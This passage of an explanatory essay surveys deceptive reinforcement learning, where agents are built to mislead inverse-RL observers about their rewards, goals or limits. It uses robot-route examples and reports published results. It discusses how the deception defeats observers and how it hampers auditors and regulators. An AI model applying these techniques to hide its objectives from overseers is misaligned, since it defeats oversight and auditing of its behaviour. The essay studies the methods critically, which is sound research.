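With a floor of 0.88, the robot takes A on 40 per cent of trips, since 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88. An unsuspecting observer who uses maximum entropy IRL infers that B is better by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The owner loses 0.12 a trip, slightly more than the 0.10 lost with an even split. B cannot look better than A if the floor is above 0.90.

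The method has more ways to mislead an observer when there are more options. If route C is worth 0.2 and the floor is 0.84, the robot can take A on 20 per cent of trips and B on 80 per cent, which makes B look like its preferred route.

Having more states gives the agent even more room to mislead the observer, because the floor applies to the total reward and the agent can choose where to give it up. Suppose the robot serves ten depots equally often. Route A is better than route B by 0.02 at nine of them and by 0.8 at the tenth. Taking B at the first nine lowers the average reward by only 0.018 a trip, and the observer gets the preferred route wrong at all nine. However, the choice hardly matters at those depots, and the robot still reveals its preference at the tenth. An owner should therefore weight each of the observer's errors by how much the choice affects the reward.

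Chirra and colleagues construct the anti-reward in two ways. The trajectory-based version is

r⁻(s, a) = −log π*(a | s)

where π* is a nearly optimal policy with a little randomness, so the actions that a good agent seldom takes score highest. In their example, three final states with true rewards of 1, 2 and 3 get anti-rewards of 4.15, 2.15 and 0.15. These equal 6.15 − 2r, which is the true reward turned upside down.

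The same happens in longer tasks if π* is exactly the optimal soft policy and the discount factor is the same. The anti-reward is then a negative multiple of the true reward plus potential shaping, so the anti-return depends only on the true return. All policies that exactly meet the floor therefore score equally. With three routes and a floor of 0.84, taking A on 20 per cent of trips and B on the rest scores the same as taking A on 80 per cent and C on the rest, although the second policy reveals that A is the best route. The formula doesn't determine which of these policies the solver returns, so an owner should run IRL on the returned policy before using it.

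The occupancy-based version compares how often two policies visit each state and take each action. It starts with a random policy and gives a high anti-reward wherever that policy goes more often than the best policy does. It then trains a new policy on this anti-reward and repeats the comparison. This gives the agent a preference among policies that meet the floor. But the best policy never visits the hazards, so the method can reward the agent for approaching them unless the owner prohibits them separately.

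### How much the deception hides

Chirra and colleagues tested both versions alongside Wang and Hegde's noise method against an observer who knew the exact occupancy measure. A correlation near 0 or an EPIC distance near 0.7 means the observer learned almost nothing about the reward function.

| Environment | Noise: correlation / EPIC | Trajectory-based: correlation / EPIC | Occupancy-based: correlation / EPIC |
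|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated | 0.31 / 0.58 | 0.30 / 0.58 | 0.67 / 0.39 |
| Four Rooms | 0.09 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.69 | 0.22 / 0.62 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.05 / 0.72 | 0.34 / 0.57 |

The trajectory-based version performs barely better than the noise, and the occupancy-based version performs worse than the noise in every environment. Each figure is an average of five repetitions, so a difference such as 0.03 versus 0.09 could easily be due to chance.

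Max Misinformation hid the reward function better than maximum-entropy randomisation except in network defence, where the deceptive policies left correlations of 0.22 to 0.46, compared with 0.09 for randomisation. But the paper's text says that deception did better in every environment. In this second comparison, the trajectory-based version had a correlation of 0.58 in random environments, nearly twice the figure in the table, so its performance seems to depend a good deal on the settings.

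The correlation also depends on which occupancy-based formula is used. One formula left a correlation of only 0.07 in Four Rooms but 0.66 in random environments, where another left 0.43. Chirra and colleagues decline to recommend any single formula.

The clearest advantage over noise is that owners can control how much return they give up, because an owner who chooses a floor of 0.88 knows what average return to expect.

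A deceptive policy of this kind always takes the same action in most states, so an observer can predict the robot's next move even while misunderstanding its purpose. One remedy is to compute several deceptive policies and pick one at random before each trip. The average return still meets the floor because each policy does. Randomising individual actions needs less computation but can push the return slightly below the floor.

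### Steering the observer to a chosen mistake

*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* replaces the floor with a weight β on deception and distinguishes three aims. Diversionary deception leads the observer to any wrong conclusion, and targeted deception leads to a particular one. Equivocal deception makes a true goal and a false one look equally likely. For the robot, with visit frequencies that add up to 1, the three behave quite differently:

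| Type | Term added to the agent's return | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Diversionary | β × squared distance from its normal occupancy | Always A until β reaches 0.1, then always B |
| Targeted, with "always B" as the false picture | −β × squared distance from the false occupancy | A on 40% of trips when β = 0.125 |
| Equivocal | −β × squared gap between visits to A and visits to B | A on 60% of trips when β = 0.25, and closer to half as β grows |

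The researchers tested all three on a simulated network with five agents, some real and the rest decoys. The observer watched 500 trajectories, ran one of three IRL algorithms and attacked the agent that seemed most important. When there was one real agent and no deception, an observer using a neural-network version of maximum entropy IRL found the real agent in at least 99 of 100 runs.

Diversionary deception showed the same sudden jump as in the robot example. With one real agent, the observer found it in all 100 runs when the weight β was 0.3 and in none when β was 0.4. But at β = 0.9 the observer found it in 42 runs, so a higher weight is not always safer. Targeted deception was more dependable, sending the observer to a chosen decoy in all 100 runs at every weight of 0.02 or more. Under equivocal deception, the observer attacked the real agent in 19 to 58 runs, depending on the weight.

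At the weights the researchers recommend, the agents kept at least 98 per cent of their best total reward, and more than 99.8 per cent under targeted and equivocal deception. This is impressive but depends on the set-up, in which a decoy earns 1 per cent of what a real agent earns, so changing a decoy's behaviour barely reduces the total. A delivery company could similarly lose little by sending empty robots along B, but a company with a single robot has no low-value decoys.

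The paper also proves an upper limit on the loss of reward, and this limit grows in proportion to β. In the example with two real agents, diversionary deception with β = 0.243 guarantees 80 per cent of the best reward. At β = 0.2, the observer still attacked a real agent in 33 of 100 runs. At β = 0.4 it never did, and the agents kept 99 per cent of the best reward, although the guarantee was only about 67 per cent. An owner who insists on a proven limit would have to accept weaker deception than the experiments suggest is possible with little loss of reward.

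### Deceiving people about a single journey

In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, an observer who watches a single trip gives each possible destination a probability proportional to exp(Δ), where Δ is 0 if the path so far is optimal for that destination and negative if it is not. Suppose there are two possible destinations. If Δ is 0 for one and −2 for the other, the first has a probability of 88 per cent. If Δ is −1 for both, each has a probability of 50 per cent.

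The ambiguity model keeps these probabilities as even as possible while choosing only actions that move the agent towards the real destination. It ignores false destinations once the path has made them implausible, because otherwise the agent zigzags between them. The irrationality model gives some weight to behaviour that makes little sense for any destination on the list.

On simulated maps, agents using the irrationality model deceived a recognition algorithm more than agents using the ambiguity model did, but they took much longer paths. When agents behaved honestly, the algorithm assigned the true destination a probability that was on average 0.24 higher than that of the most likely false one. The ambiguity model reduced this difference to 0.16, and the most irrational agent reduced it to 0.01. That agent's paths were sometimes more than four times as long as an honest agent's.

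The researchers then showed partial paths to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After seeing a quarter of the path, people made guesses that were close to random even for an honest agent. The deceptive agents misled people more when there were five possible destinations than when there were three. With three destinations and three-quarters of the path visible, people guessed slightly more accurately for the ambiguity model than for the honest agent. The difference was less than 3 per cent, and the researchers attribute it to noise.

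The warning also made people suspicious of honest behaviour. Early in an honest agent's path, they often judged a false destination more likely than the one the agent was heading directly towards. However, participants earned four dollars for about twelve minutes' work, and a thief with more at stake would presumably think harder.

This kind of deception hides the agent's destination only until the agent arrives, so it protects a convoy on a single journey much better than a robot that makes the same delivery every morning.

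### Hiding a limit and spoiling a copy

Pattanayak and colleagues' scheme hides a radar's power budget, although its name, inverse-inverse reinforcement learning, suggests a defence against IRL in general. A hostile target sends interference to the radar, which responds with the signal that gives the clearest reading within that budget. The target already knows what the radar maximises and wants to work out the budget.

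The target uses a test from economics that checks whether a series of choices fits some budget and by what margin. The radar changes its spending limits as little as possible, measured by the sum of squared changes, so that its true budget passes the test by a smaller margin. In a simulation with 100 rounds of interference, hiding the budget more effectively required larger departures from it. Such departures may be acceptable when the budget is a spending goal, but not when it is a physical limit such as the capacity of a robot's battery.

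Adversarial policy ensembles protect the policy instead of the reward. The owner trains several policies that all work well and switches between them, so that someone who copies the mixture gets a bad policy. For example, one robot may pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, while a copy that averages their steering drives into it. The owner's robots avoid a catastrophe, but the copy may cause one and hurt bystanders who had no part in the copying.

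Antidistillation sampling, introduced in 2025, applies a similar idea to language models. It changes how a model generates text so that training a rival model on its written reasoning is less effective, while its answers stay useful. The method protects the model's abilities from being copied but does not hide the reward function that shaped them.

### What a clean safety record proves

A floor on average return allows rare disasters. Chirra and colleagues note that the agent in Frozen Lake has to avoid the holes to meet the floor. However, the floor only limits how often the agent can fall in. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 a step when it stays out of the holes and about −1 a step when it falls in near the start. With a floor of 0.8, it can fall into a hole in about one run in 19.

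Because Max Misinformation is a linear program, an owner who knows how the environment responds to actions can add a direct limit on catastrophes:

Σ d(s, a) ≤ κ, summed over the unacceptable states

If the agent can never leave such a state, the probability of reaching one within H steps is at most κ/γᴴ. With κ = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and H = 100, that is 0.27 per cent. The bound divides by γᴴ because discounting gives later disasters less weight, and an owner who left this out would underestimate the risk.

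Testing gives weaker assurance than many people expect. If each run has a probability p of ending in catastrophe, 300 independent runs all end safely with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent at p = 0.0099, so after 300 clean runs, the owner can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. At that rate, a fleet of 100 robots, each making one trip a day, could average one accident a day. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, the owner needs about 30,000 clean runs.

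Testing takes fewer runs if the simulator starts in dangerous states. Suppose the robot comes close to the canal on 2 per cent of trips and can only fall in from there. If 300 runs that start beside the canal all end safely, the risk per trip is below about 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.02 per cent. This assumes that the owner has measured the 2 per cent accurately and that the runs start from typical positions. The method works only for dangers the owner has thought of. The owner also has to repeat the tests after changing the deception, since a new false trail takes the robot to different places.

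### An observer who knows the method

Chirra and colleagues tested two observers who knew that the agent was deceiving them. Both grouped the places the agent visited often into clusters, since each cluster might hold either real targets or decoys. One then applied IRL to a random cluster, and the other to the most visited cluster. Both recovered worse rewards than ordinary IRL did, and the researchers conclude that ordinary IRL remains a strong strategy even for an observer who suspects deception.

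However, both observers discarded much of their data, and neither used the details of the algorithm. An observer could instead run Max Misinformation on each plausible reward function and compare the predicted behaviour with the robot's actual behaviour. If the rewards for A and B are (1.0, 0.8) and the floor is 0.88, the algorithm takes A on 40 per cent of trips. If the rewards are (0.8, 1.0), it takes A on 60 per cent. An observer who knows the method and sees 40 per cent can conclude that A is better. After 100 trips with that split, the odds in favour of A are about 3,300 to 1, the same as an observer would get against a robot that randomises with a floor of 0.92.

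The owner could toss a coin in secret to decide whether the robot will exaggerate its preference for A or fake one for B. This hides the answer but loses some reward, and no other scheme that fully hides the answer loses less on average. Suppose the observer considers the two reward functions equally likely. To learn nothing, the observer must see the same behaviour under both. A robot that takes A on a share p of trips earns 0.8 + 0.2p if A is better and 1.0 − 0.2p if B is better. The average is 0.90 for every p, including an even split.

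This loss applies only if the observer has learned the method and the owner wants to hide the reward function completely. An observer who knows less may stay fooled for a long time, especially in a large environment where testing every plausible reward function takes too much computation. There is little evidence about observers who know the method, though. Pattanayak and colleagues leave them to future work, and so does *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*.

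### The cost to honest auditors

Both thieves and auditors run IRL on an agent's behaviour. Auditors do so to find out what the agent is really pursuing, as in IR3 (2026). A policy that misleads a competitor also misleads a regulator, researcher or customer who can observe only the agent's behaviour.

Deception can also hide an attack. A robot with an honest policy takes A every day, so the owner can tell something is wrong if it suddenly makes several trips by B. If the owner already sends the robot by B on 60 per cent of trips, an attacker who poisons the rewards can add more trips by B less noticeably. The owner should keep a private record of the planned share for each route and investigate when the actual share differs.

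An owner can give an auditor the true reward function in confidence, but the auditor cannot confirm it from the robot's behaviour alone. If the owner declares rewards of (1.0, 0.8) and a deception floor of 0.88, the auditor expects the robot to choose A on 40 per cent of trips. An honest but somewhat random robot with rewards of (0.8, 1.0) could choose A equally often. To tell the two apart, the auditor has to inspect the training code and records, or retrain the agent from the declared reward and check that this produces the same policy.

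The deception does little harm to an auditor with that access, but much more to outsiders, who often have only the system's behaviour as evidence. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for something like ranger patrols, where a leak helps poachers and an official body can inspect the plans. It is much weaker for a recommender system that millions of people use, if the company that runs it won't let anyone else see the reward function.
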